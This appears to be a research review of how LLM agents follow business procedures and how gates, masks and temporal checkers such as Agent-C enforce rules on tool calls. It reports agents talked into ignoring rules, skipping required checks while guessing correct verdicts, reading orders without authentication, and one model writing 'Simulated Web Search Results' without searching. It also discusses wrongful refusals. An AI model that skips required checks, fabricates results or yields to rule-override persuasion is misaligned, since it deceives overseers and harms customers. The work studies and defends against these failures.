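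In March 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Models trained for long reasoning did better. On the 130 healthcare tasks, OpenAI's o1 passed 92%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores fell when the rules were more complex or when users tried to persuade the agent to ignore them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's healthcare score fell as low as 25%. The June 2025 version, which covered 18 models, again found that users could easily persuade agents to ignore the rules.

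### SOPBench with models from 2026

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SOPBench with newer models. Their main comparison uses 125 banking tasks. The model should provide the service in 39 of them and refuse in the other 86. They presented the rules in three ways, none of which blocks a call. The first is the benchmark's own prose. The second is pseudo-code (text laid out like a computer program), which a program translates from the coded rules, pairing each rule with the tools that can check it. The third shows the model only the part of the pseudo-code it is currently carrying out.

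| Model | Original prose | Full pseudo-code | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved because it refused more often when it should. It passed 69% of the refusal tasks with the original prose, 93% with the full pseudo-code, and 100% with one part at a time. Its score on tasks that called for the service stayed between 72% and 77%. It wrongly refused at most about a quarter of those tasks, and probably fewer, because an agent can also fail them by using the wrong arguments or skipping a check.

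Showing the pseudo-code one part at a time harmed the two weakest models. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had already performed the service. In 19 of its 64 failed runs, the database was correct and no constraint was broken, but the sequence of calls was wrong. With the full pseudo-code in the prompt, no model failed because of call order alone.

Across all seven domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 88% of 819 tasks with the full pseudo-code. Based on the percentages Yu, Yin and colleagues report, about 74 of its 97 failures were on tasks where it should have refused. A gate is well suited to these cases. If one had turned all of them into correct refusals without blocking anything else, the score would have been about 97%.

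These results are hard to compare with those from 2025 because the program that runs the agent also affects scores. On the official leaderboard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.2% on the full set of banking tasks. In the new tests, the same model scored 65.6% with the same prose rules, and Yu, Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to their program. They also left out nine banking tasks that no earlier run had passed. Those tasks involve three services, and the researchers confirmed faults in the simulated bank behind two of them. If the nine omitted tasks count as failures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score with the original prose rules falls from 70.4% to 65.7%.

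### SOP-Bench: right answers without the required checks

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, June 2025) gives an agent a business procedure, such as classifying dangerous goods or registering a patient, and tools that return stored results. The agent succeeds if its final answer matches the reference answer.

The first version had 1,811 tasks. Agents that used the model's built-in tool-calling format averaged 27%, and ReAct agents averaged 48%. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) presented a later version in August 2026, with 2,411 tasks in 12 domains. Of the 11 models tested on it, Claude 4 Opus scored highest, at 72.4% with ReAct.

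Much of this increase probably comes from changes to the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024, scored 65.4% on the new version, well above the old average. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 4.5 Opus (68.3%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (63.3%) both scored below Claude 4 Opus. Scores also varied widely between procedures. The best agent registered every patient correctly, but no agent was right on more than 58% of the "know your business" tasks, which involve checking whether a company is what it claims to be.

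These scores measure only task success, so they don't distinguish between skipped checks, calls in the wrong order and wrong arguments. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) examined traces from four open-weight models, which they ran on 13 of the procedures in July and August 2026, again with the rules in the prompt. They counted the runs in which an agent called at least half of the expected tools. Kimi K2.5 did so in 95% of runs, GLM 5 in 92%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 86% and the small Ministral 3 8B in 76%. The measure ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so true compliance was probably lower.

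In the "know your business" tasks, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had skipped the required checks. The share was 48% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models. A correct answer can be misleading because a bank that must verify a company's registration still has not done so if the agent only guessed the right verdict. Across all the procedures, correct answers with skipped checks were much rarer, at 2% to 5% of runs.

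Following a procedure can also produce the wrong answer if a tool is faulty. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its barcode checker compared the wrong values. Following that procedure exactly gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases, and agents that avoided the tools scored higher.

### Clearer rules helped as much as better models

Schabert and Peters also rewrote the procedures using words such as MUST and SHOULD, which internet standards define precisely. The new text named the exact tool for each step, stated the thresholds for each decision and covered unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83% with the rewritten procedures, though the new keywords were not enough by themselves.

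Yu, Yin and colleagues found something similar on SOPBench. When they added instructions for checking each rule to the end of the original prose, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 70.4% to 76.8%, which could be chance. The full gain came only when they put each rule next to its checking instructions. This arrangement is worth trying before adding a gate, since it only requires editing the prompt.

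Oddly, after the rules were rewritten to be clearer, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers that it reached without following the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters think the precise wording let the model work out the answer without calling the tools.

They then gave the agent the procedure one step at a time, releasing each new step only after the agent reported on the current one. This eliminated nearly all of the answers given without checks. However, the three larger models' overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and it fell most on procedures where the agent needed to look ahead.

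### CCTU: many restrictions at once

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds restrictions to 200 existing tool-use tasks. The restrictions fall into 12 types, including limits on the number of tool calls, rules about order and requirements for the final answer. A typical task combines seven types. An order rule might require the agent to get authorization before reading certain data.

In CCTU, a program checks every step. If the agent calls a tool too early, the program rejects the call and names the tool that should have come first. CCTU's perfect solve rate counts only runs that solved the task without breaking any rule, so it measures obedience to the prompt. Its solve rate also includes runs in which the agent broke a rule and then corrected itself.

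In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest perfect solve rate of nine models, at 18.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect solve rate of 14.8%, but its solve rate was 34.2%, compared with 24.5% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 broke more rules but used the error messages better. It corrected 65% of its violations, whereas OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. A gate's contribution to task success therefore depends on how well the model responds to a rejection.

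The most common violations behind these low scores were making too many tool calls and leaving required content out of the final answer, not calling tools in the wrong order. Ye and colleagues added no rules about order or simultaneous calls to the 50 tasks that require a single lookup, and the best perfect solve rate on those tasks was 24.7%. It was 23.3% on the 50 tasks where one lookup depends on another and order rules can apply.

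The models less often called nonexistent tools, omitted arguments or passed arguments of the wrong type, and they usually corrected these errors after feedback. CCTU cannot measure wrongful refusals separately, because every task has a solution and an agent that gives up simply fails the task.

### Does it help to remove irrelevant tools?

An agent can also break a rule because it picks the wrong tool from a long list. To test for this, SOPBench provides either all of a domain's tools (the full set) or only those relevant to the current task (the oracle set). If an agent fails with the full set but succeeds with the oracle set, it probably had trouble choosing a tool rather than understanding the rule.

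The comparison is somewhat confounded, though, because an agent that sees only tools for checking a balance and transferring money has a strong hint that it should check the balance. A real system also has no oracle, so it would need a filter to predict which tools are relevant, and the filter might hide one that the agent needs.

Nandi and colleagues ran a similar test on an SOP-Bench procedure for annotating video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 20.8% of the tasks with 26 tools and in 37% with only the six relevant ones, so it still failed most of the time without the distractors. Agents can sometimes do well with a long list of tools, however. The best agent scored 95% on another procedure, for classifying videos, which has 25 tools.

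### The newest models

The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appear to have no published scores on these three benchmarks. Tests of such models mostly measure task success. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks published in October, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.3%. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56% across 16 models. On 30 of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's result changed between two runs, so a model may fail a task it has completed before.

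*EverydayBench* (November 2026) applies a stricter standard to everyday digital work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 met it on 55% of the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 49%. A model can fail a task by giving an incomplete answer as well as by taking a forbidden action, so these scores are weak evidence of whether models obey action rules.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent test that scores the outcome and the process separately. It tested seven somewhat older models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer reports a bank error orally, and the agent must explain that the bank needs written confirmation and say where to send it.

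The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the process in only 14%. GLM-5.1 did best on this combined measure at 22%, and GPT-5.4 scored 21%. A second language model judged what the agents had told the customers. Its errors probably don't explain the gap between 69% and 14%, because a human expert agreed with 95% of the failures it marked during development.

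However, most of these failures did not involve tool calls. In 329 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome through a faulty process, only the language-model judge found a problem, such as a missing notice or a misleading promise. The other 137 runs broke at least one coded rule about order, permissions or confirmed details. One ordering rule for insurance accounted for 47 of them.

### Will better models make external rules unnecessary?

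There is a good case that models will obey action rules that are only written in the prompt. Reasoning models were already far ahead of other models on SOPBench in early 2025. By July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Yu, Yin and colleagues describe as low-cost, had without a gate refused all 86 banking requests that it should have refused. Some of the remaining failures come from vague rules or faulty benchmarks, which developers can fix without adding a gate.

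Gates also block some correct calls, and this drawback matters more as models improve. If an agent makes a forbidden call 1% of the time, and a gate catches all of these but also rejects 2% of the correct calls, about two thirds of the gate's rejections are false blocks. A model that understands a rule's purpose might also handle a case that the rule's author did not foresee, which a simple gate cannot do. A model can also follow rules about what to tell a customer, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.

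Most developers would accept part of this argument, and so would I. Better models should need a gate less often, but the benchmarks don't yet show that they can do without one.

The evidence for a steady trend is weak. The SOPBench scores from 2025 and 2026 come from different programs, the SOP-Bench tasks changed between versions, and CCTU has results from only one date.

A model that correctly refuses all 86 forbidden requests in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 4%, because the test is so small. Even a 1% failure rate would lead to 100 forbidden calls a day at a company that receives 10,000 forbidden requests a day. A correctly written gate with current data would stop those calls.

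A more capable model may also be better at reaching the right answer without the required checks, as Kimi K2.5 did in the "know your business" tasks. Training that rewards only correct answers would do little to discourage this. The SOPBench results on users who argue against the rules date from 2025 and may not hold for newer models, so persuasion is also still an open problem.

Clearly written rules may be enough for a strong model when actions are reversible and low-stakes. For irreversible actions, Yu, Yin and colleagues recommend a hard check in the tool itself, despite the perfect refusal score in their banking test.

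## Can generation be restricted so that an invalid call is never produced?

A program can restrict generation so that a model never produces a malformed tool call. It can also rule out forbidden calls, but only if it can work out which calls the current state allows before the model writes one. Neither restriction ensures that the model chooses the right call from those that remain.

The basic technique, called action masking, comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

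### How an action mask works

An action mask is a function *m*(*a*, *s*) that equals 1 if action *a* is allowed in state *s*, and 0 if it isn't. The allowed set contains every action with a 1:

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *m*(*a*, *s*) = 1 }

The agent's neural network gives each action a score, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of them all. With a mask, the program first replaces the logit of every forbidden action with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. If π(*a* | *s*) is the original probability of action *a*, the new probability is:

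πᵐ(*a* | *s*) = *m*(*a*, *s*) π(*a* | *s*) / Σ_b *m*(*b*, *s*) π(*b* | *s*)

Suppose the refund agent has read the order, but the customer hasn't agreed to the refund yet:

| Tool | Original probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify_customer | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| read_order | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| obtain_confirmation | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| issue_refund | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The three allowed actions had a total probability of 0.50, so the program divides each one's probability by 0.50. The agent can no longer issue the refund early, and it will most likely ask for confirmation. But it now has a 40% chance of repeating a step it has already taken, because the mask excludes only forbidden actions, and a useless repeat is still allowed.

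### Training with and without a mask

A mask can also help an agent learn. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, trained an agent to keep a company's electricity use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning, which it could do only three times a day. Without a mask, the agent failed all 100 test runs. With accurate forecasts and a mask that let it switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast was high, it succeeded in all 100.

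*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without a mask can go wrong. For example, an agent may have to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is impossible in the corridor, so training keeps lowering its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the probability of descending also falls at the staircase, before the agent has reached it.

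Under certain conditions, this fall is exponential. In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the agent's probability of descending at a staircase began at about 0.023 and dropped below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The agent relearned the action only after it had visited staircases often enough.

Masking prevented this collapse but made the agents dependent on the mask. The largest masked agent scored 45.6 in Craftax, compared with 43.9 for the unmasked one. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the masked agent's score fell to −0.9 because it had never needed to learn when an action was possible. Training the network to also predict the mask solved most of the problem, and an agent that used its own predicted mask scored 43.2.

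These were small networks trained from scratch. A language model has already learned something about when people open doors or issue refunds, so the effects may well be weaker in language models. Still, developers who train an agent with a mask should test it without one before removing the mask in production.

### Putting the mask into words

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to language models that play chess. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and a program checks the model's answer. If the move is not on the list, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. The program doesn't change any logits, so the model can still write an illegal move, although training makes this less likely.

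The list's main purpose is to make the model try different moves. In each position, the model proposes a group of moves. If the best move is not among them, the program removes those moves from the list and prompts the model again. On 10,000 chess puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the shrinking list.

This method suits chess because each position has a limited number of legal moves and a program can list them exactly. Zhang and colleagues expect that tasks with very large sets of actions will need a way to generate candidates while the agent runs.

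### Why tool calls are harder to mask

A program can list all four of the refund agent's tool names, just as it can list the legal moves in a chess position. But arguments are often open text. For example, a tool for sending email accepts any message, so no program can list every possible call and mark each one as allowed or forbidden.

The allowed set also depends on the state. In chess, the board shows everything needed to determine the legal moves. The refund agent's program would have to look up whether the order is "delivered", which it can't do until the model has written the order number as an argument. The program can instead look up all of the customer's orders in advance, but this becomes impractical if the agent can choose from millions of records.

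Finally, a language model writes a call token by token, so the program has to apply the mask to tokens instead of whole actions.

### From a schema to a token mask

Grammar-based constrained decoding does this for the form of a call. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of text are well-formed. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced the process through the code of SGLang, a program for running language models:

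1. The developer supplies a schema in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For tool calls, this would combine the schemas of all the tools.
2. A grammar engine, such as XGrammar, turns the schema into a finite-state machine. This is a map of the positions a text can be in, with the tokens that may come next at each position.
3. Before the model chooses a token, the program looks up the current position and sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity.
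4. The model chooses from the remaining tokens, and the machine moves to the next position.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the text is complete.

For the refund agent, the first token has to open the JSON object. When the model reaches the tool name, it can only write tokens that lead to one of the four names. If it writes "issue_", the only possible continuation is "refund". In the amount field, it can write digits but not words. It can't close the object until it has supplied every required argument.

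Masking tokens differs from masking whole calls, however, because the program looks only one token ahead. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this myopic. Suppose the shop adds a tool called issue_voucher. The customer's order is still pending, so the program removes issue_refund from the list of names. The model begins with "issue_" 90% of the time and "read_" 10% of the time. After "issue_", it would continue with "refund" 99% of the time and "voucher" 1% of the time.

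The program allows "issue_" because issue_voucher starts that way. It then blocks "refund", so the model has to write "voucher". The agent issues a voucher 90% of the time, although the model originally gave that call a probability of 0.9%. A mask over whole names would have produced issue_voucher about 8% of the time and read_order about 92%. Methods that correct for this distortion can only approximate the exact result. A simpler precaution is to choose tool names that each start with a different token.

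### Well-formed calls and permitted calls

As long as the model doesn't reach its token limit before finishing the call, the grammar guarantees that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. The call may still come at the wrong time or contain false information.

| Call by the refund agent | Well-formed? | Permitted? | What the customer wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund with no order number | No | No | No |
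| A refund before the customer has confirmed | Yes | No | Not yet |
| A confirmed refund for the wrong one of two delivered orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| A confirmed refund for the right order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A grammar made from the tool schemas prevents only the call in the first row. *ARID* (2026), a system that extracts information from industrial maintenance orders, has the same limit. All of its output followed the JSON grammar, but the grammar could not correct a wrong component or repair action.

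The program can prevent the call in the second row by rebuilding the grammar after each call with only the tool names that are now allowed. It could also limit the order number to those of orders the customer has confirmed. Agent-C, a system covered in the next section, instead backtracks during generation when a call would break an ordering rule. But no grammar can prevent the call in the third row unless the program has already identified which order the customer meant.

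### When the agent should not call a tool

Sometimes a model should not call any tool. A grammar that contains only tool names forces a call, so developers usually add an option such as "None". Even then, small models may output it too rarely.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 400 tasks, each with a request and ten tools. One tool was suitable in half of the tasks, and none was in the other half. Lee prompted the models to answer "None" if no tool fitted, and the grammar allowed that answer. Lee ran the tasks in English and Korean, which gave six comparisons between free and constrained generation.

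The grammar made the models better at choosing a tool in all six comparisons, by 10 to 63 points. But in four of them, it made the models clearly worse at declining to call one. The smallest model correctly declined 65% of the English requests without the grammar and only 35.5% with it. Averaged over both kinds of task, the grammar still raised accuracy by 7.7 points, but that gain doesn't justify the additional unnecessary calls if those calls move money.

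Lee also compared the constrained answers with free answers cut off after one line. The grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, 545 of which had contained no readable answer before. Lee concludes that a grammar repairs a model's output but doesn't improve its judgment. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so frontier models may not show the same loss.

A grammar can also block every tool call by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv found this in a working business system that required the agent's final answer to be in JSON. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with "<", and the JSON grammar never allowed that character. Several open-weight models stopped calling tools altogether but still answered in the required format. One filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without searching. The researchers fixed this by letting the agent use its tools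 first and applying the grammar only to the final answer.

### Does constrained decoding harm the answers?

The evidence on answer quality is mixed, and most of it comes from maths and reasoning problems. Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Two recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free text.

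Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement itself does no harm. They compared free and constrained generation, using the same prompt and required format, in models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Constrained generation did at least as well. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the grammar also contained facts about the answer, such as its exact number of letters.

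They also give a proof. Let *Y*\* be the correct answer and *P*(*Y*\*) the probability that the model writes it after a given piece of reasoning. At each step *t* on the way to *Y*\*, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allows. The program divides by *Z*ₜ at each step, so the probability with the grammar is:

*P*_C(*Y*\*) = *P*(*Y*\*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T) ≥ *P*(*Y*\*)

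No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so the division can't make the correct answer less likely. In the voucher example, if read_order was the right call, its probability was 10% both before and after the mask. But the mask replaced an impossible refund with a voucher that the shop would have issued.

The proof assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer and that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. A grammar that applies while the model is reasoning can change that reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite grammar, with no room to reason, can solve fewer kinds of problem.

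*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found nearly the opposite of *The Format Tax*. Asking for JSON reduced accuracy little or not at all, and most of the loss came from enforcing the format. On 200 school maths problems, enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The models ran without their separate thinking stage, which may have increased the loss.

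Developers should therefore measure the effect on their own model. They can also reduce the risk by letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only when it starts to write the call. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a grammar can limit which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

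### A softer method from 2024

The World Knowledge Model (Qiao et al., 2024) makes unsuitable actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Its knowledge comes from successful traces, which record what an expert did next in a similar situation, rather than from hand-written rules.

To build the knowledge base, a language model reads each expert trace and summarises the state at every step, for example "You have found the book and need a lamp". The program stores each summary with the action before it and the action after it. When the agent is working on a new task, the method chooses each action as follows:

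1. A trained knowledge model summarises the current state.
2. The program finds the *N* most similar stored summaries that have the same previous action. Qiao and colleagues set *N* to 3,000.
3. It counts how often each action came next. If action *a* came next *N*ₐ times, then *p*_know(*a*) = *N*ₐ / *N*.
4. It takes the agent's own probability for each action, *p*_agent(*a*), based on the first token of the action.
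5. It mixes the two and picks the action with the highest score:

score(*a*) = γ *p*_agent(*a*) + (1 − γ) *p*_know(*a*)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the agent's own choice. It was 0.4 for the household tasks in ALFWorld.

In the refund example, the agent gave issue_refund a probability of 0.50 and obtain_confirmation 0.30. Suppose that 70% of similar traces continued with a confirmation and 10% with a refund. With γ at 0.4, the confirmation scores 0.54 and the refund 0.26, so the agent asks for confirmation first. But if the agent had given the refund 0.95 and the confirmation 0.03, the refund would score 0.44 and the confirmation 0.43, so the agent would issue the refund. Soft weighting therefore can't rule out a forbidden call.

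In ALFWorld, 32.86% of runs on seen tasks contained an invalid action, one run fewer than with KnowAgent. On unseen tasks, the share was 29.85%, about 15 points lower than with KnowAgent and 7 points lower than with ETO. With Mistral-7B, the agent completed 76.87% of unseen tasks.

The mixing may not account for much of the improvement, because the knowledge model also writes general advice at the start of each task. When Qiao and colleagues kept the advice but turned off the mixing, the agent completed 75.37% of the unseen tasks, two fewer tasks than with the mixing. On the 140 seen tasks, it completed six more with the mixing than without it. They did not report how many invalid actions remained without the mixing. The complete method took about 2.5 times as long to run as the agent alone.

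### What happens when the knowledge is wrong?

If a hard mask wrongly excludes the correct action, the agent cannot choose it, however high a probability the model gave it. In another experiment by Stappert and colleagues, an agent decided how much stock to order. The masks kept its orders close to, or no lower than, the amount given by a standard rule of thumb. The masked agents had lower costs when running out of stock was expensive, but when running out was cheap, the rule of thumb was a poor guide and the agent without a mask did best.

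With soft weighting, γ determines whether a confident agent can overrule bad knowledge. If every retrieved trace supports the same wrong action and γ is 0.4, that action scores at least 0.6 and the correct one at most 0.4, so the agent can't overrule the knowledge base even if it is certain of the correct action. With γ at 0.7, the value Qiao and colleagues used for science experiments, the correct action always scores highest if the agent gives it a probability above about 71%.

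Qiao and colleagues also tested setting γ to 0, so that the knowledge base alone chooses the action. The agent then completed 1.58% of the seen household tasks and none of the unseen ones. This setting is stricter than a typical mask, which leaves the agent some choice, but the result shows that recorded examples can fail badly as strict rules. The examples showed what experts had done in the training tasks, and other actions may have been just as valid.

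A hard mask therefore makes most sense for a definite rule that would be harmful to break, such as getting the customer's agreement before issuing a refund. Soft weighting suits habits better, such as looking for an egg in the fridge first, because a good agent sometimes needs to depart from them.

Mistakes in a hard mask can also be hard to notice. When a gate wrongly rejects a call, the agent gets an error message and the rejected call appears in the log. With a mask, the model never writes the call, so the trace contains only what it wrote instead. Developers can partly make up for this by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found no clear relation between this amount and lost refusals when the mask removed less than about 48% of the probability, but lost refusals rose steeply above that level.

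## How can a checker enforce the order of calls over a whole run?

A checker can enforce the order of calls by recording the run and testing each new call against that record before it executes. If the ordering rule is correct, this reliably stops a call that comes too early. It works less well for a step the agent must take eventually, because the agent can end the run without taking it.

The main example is Agent-C, a research system from December 2025. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, it raised the compliance of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 38% to 100% of runs. The share of runs that both complied and completed the task rose from 26% to 53%, so nearly half of the compliant runs still did not complete the task.

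### AgentSpec: trigger, check and enforcement

A simpler system appeared in March 2025. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The agent may be about to act, the state may have changed, or the agent may be about to finish.
- The check is a list of conditions, such as "the recipient is not a family member".
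- The enforcement is what the program does if all the conditions hold. It can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise, the program pauses and asks the user to approve it.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated robot or drove a simulated car. The robot's hazardous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, fell into ten categories. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. It also completed slightly fewer safe tasks with the rules (54.3% instead of 58.6%), probably because they blocked some harmless actions.

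The coding agent received 750 risky requests and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 of them harmless and let those run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Of the 89 programs that the rules didn't flag, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. Checking the conditions took less than three milliseconds on average.

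These tests mostly concern single dangerous actions. AgentSpec can also enforce order, because a condition can be any function of the trace, but the developer has to write the code that searches the trace for the earlier call. Agent-C's rule language has that search built in.

### Agent-C's five kinds of rule

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of rule for Agent-C. The examples below use the refund agent, with an extra tool for sending receipts.

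| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | If the agent calls B, it must have called A earlier. | A refund requires an earlier confirmation for the same order. |
| After | If the agent calls A, it must call B later. | After a refund, the agent must send a receipt for the same order. |
| Seq | The run must contain A and, later, B. | The run must include reading an order and then refunding it. |
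| Forall | Every call to A must meet a condition. | No refund may exceed $500. |
| Exists | The run must contain a call to A that meets a condition. | The agent must identify the customer at some point. |

Before and Seq are easy to confuse. An agent that never issues a refund satisfies the table's Before rule, since there is no refund to justify, but breaks the Seq rule.

In the formal notation, a Before rule names the later tool *P* first, then the earlier tool *P′*. Each has a condition, φ₁ and φ₂. The rule Before(*P*, φ₁, *P′*, φ₂) means:

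∀*t*: (call *t* is to *P* and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: (call *t′* is to *P′* and φ₂ holds)

In words, every call to *P* that meets the first condition must come after at least one call to *P′* that meets the second. An After rule has the same form, except that the call to *P′* must come later (*t′* > *t*).

The conditions can compare the arguments of the two calls, so a rule can require a confirmation for the same order. A Before rule can also use the output of the earlier call and facts about the state. The developers of each tool supply those facts by writing small read-only functions, such as one that returns the owner of an order. Agent-C needs these functions because the trace doesn't always contain the relevant information. For example, an agent may never have looked up how a customer originally paid.

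Developers can join rules with "and", "or" and "not", but a chain of Before rules may be stricter than they intended. Suppose they want the agent to read an order, ask for confirmation and then issue a refund. If they write this as two Before rules, the agent can't ask for confirmation before reading the order, even in a run without a refund.

### Authentication on a short trace

The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer, by email address or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Kamath and colleagues ran this task with DynaGuard, a system in which a second language model judges whether the agent is following the written policy. The agent read the order and told the customer what was in it without first checking who she was.

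Agent-C's rule for this case is a Before rule. Before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, and three conditions must hold:

- The lookup didn't return "user not found".
- The customer ID that it returned matches the order's owner in the database.
- The order exists.

A second version of the rule covers identification by name and postcode, and the agent needs to satisfy only one of them. The following invented run shows how the email rule works:

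| Step | Proposed call | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Sofia's order | The trace contains no lookup. | Reject |
| 2 | Look up a misspelt email address | No rule restricts this call. | Accept (the tool returns "user not found") |
| 3 | Read Sofia's order | There was a lookup, but it failed. | Reject |
| 4 | Look up the correct address | No rule restricts this call. | Accept (the tool returns Sofia's ID) |
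| 5 | Read Sofia's order | The ID matches the order's owner. | Accept |
| 6 | Read another customer's order | The order belongs to someone else. | Reject |

A rule that compared only tool names would have accepted steps 3 and 6, because a lookup came earlier in both cases. Rejected calls don't count as earlier steps, since Agent-C adds a call to the trace only after accepting it.

### From a proposed call to a decision

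With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, the program deletes it and the model writes it again.
2. When the call is complete, the program reads the facts about the state that the rules for this tool require.
3. The program adds the call to a copy of the trace, and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
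4. A solver checks whether the formula can be true, which means that at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. Agent-C uses Z3, a widely used program for such problems.
5. If there is such a continuation, the tool runs. If not, the program deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again.
6. If the model uses up its attempts, the program records an error message instead of a call. The message becomes part of the next prompt, so the model can change its plan.

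During a run, the trace so far (τ) counts as compliant with the set of rules (Ψ) as long as τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable.

Deleting part of a call, or backtracking, requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies don't fully provide for closed models. For those models, Agent-C waits for the complete call and checks it in the same way. If the call fails the check, Agent-C discards it and sends the prompt again.

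Because the solver checks whether the run can still continue without breaking a rule, Agent-C can also detect dead ends. Suppose the agent must send a receipt after every refund, and may not send anything once it has closed the case. If the agent issues a refund and then tries to close the case without sending the receipt, Agent-C rejects the call because the receipt could no longer be sent. A checker that only looked for missing earlier steps would allow the call, since neither rule requires a step before closing.

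However, the solver shows only that a compliant continuation is logically possible. The model might never produce one, or the receipt tool might not be working.

### Why some rules can only be judged at the end

If the agent proposes a refund and the earlier calls don't include the customer's confirmation, no later call can correct the order. The solver therefore finds no compliant continuation, and Agent-C can reject the refund before any money is sent.

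An After rule, by contrast, can be violated only when the agent tries to end the run. Until then, the agent can still send the receipt that must follow a refund. By the time a missing receipt counts as a violation, the refund has already gone through. The same applies to Exists and Seq rules, which require certain calls without saying when the agent must make them.

Agent-C therefore runs a separate check when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. It adds an end marker to the trace to show that no more calls will follow, and the solver tests the rules again. The run ends normally if the rules hold and in an error state if they don't. As published, the algorithm doesn't send the agent back to complete the missing step, but the error lets an employee follow up on an omission that would otherwise go unnoticed. This matters because omissions were by far the most common failure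 in the tests by Anand and colleagues.

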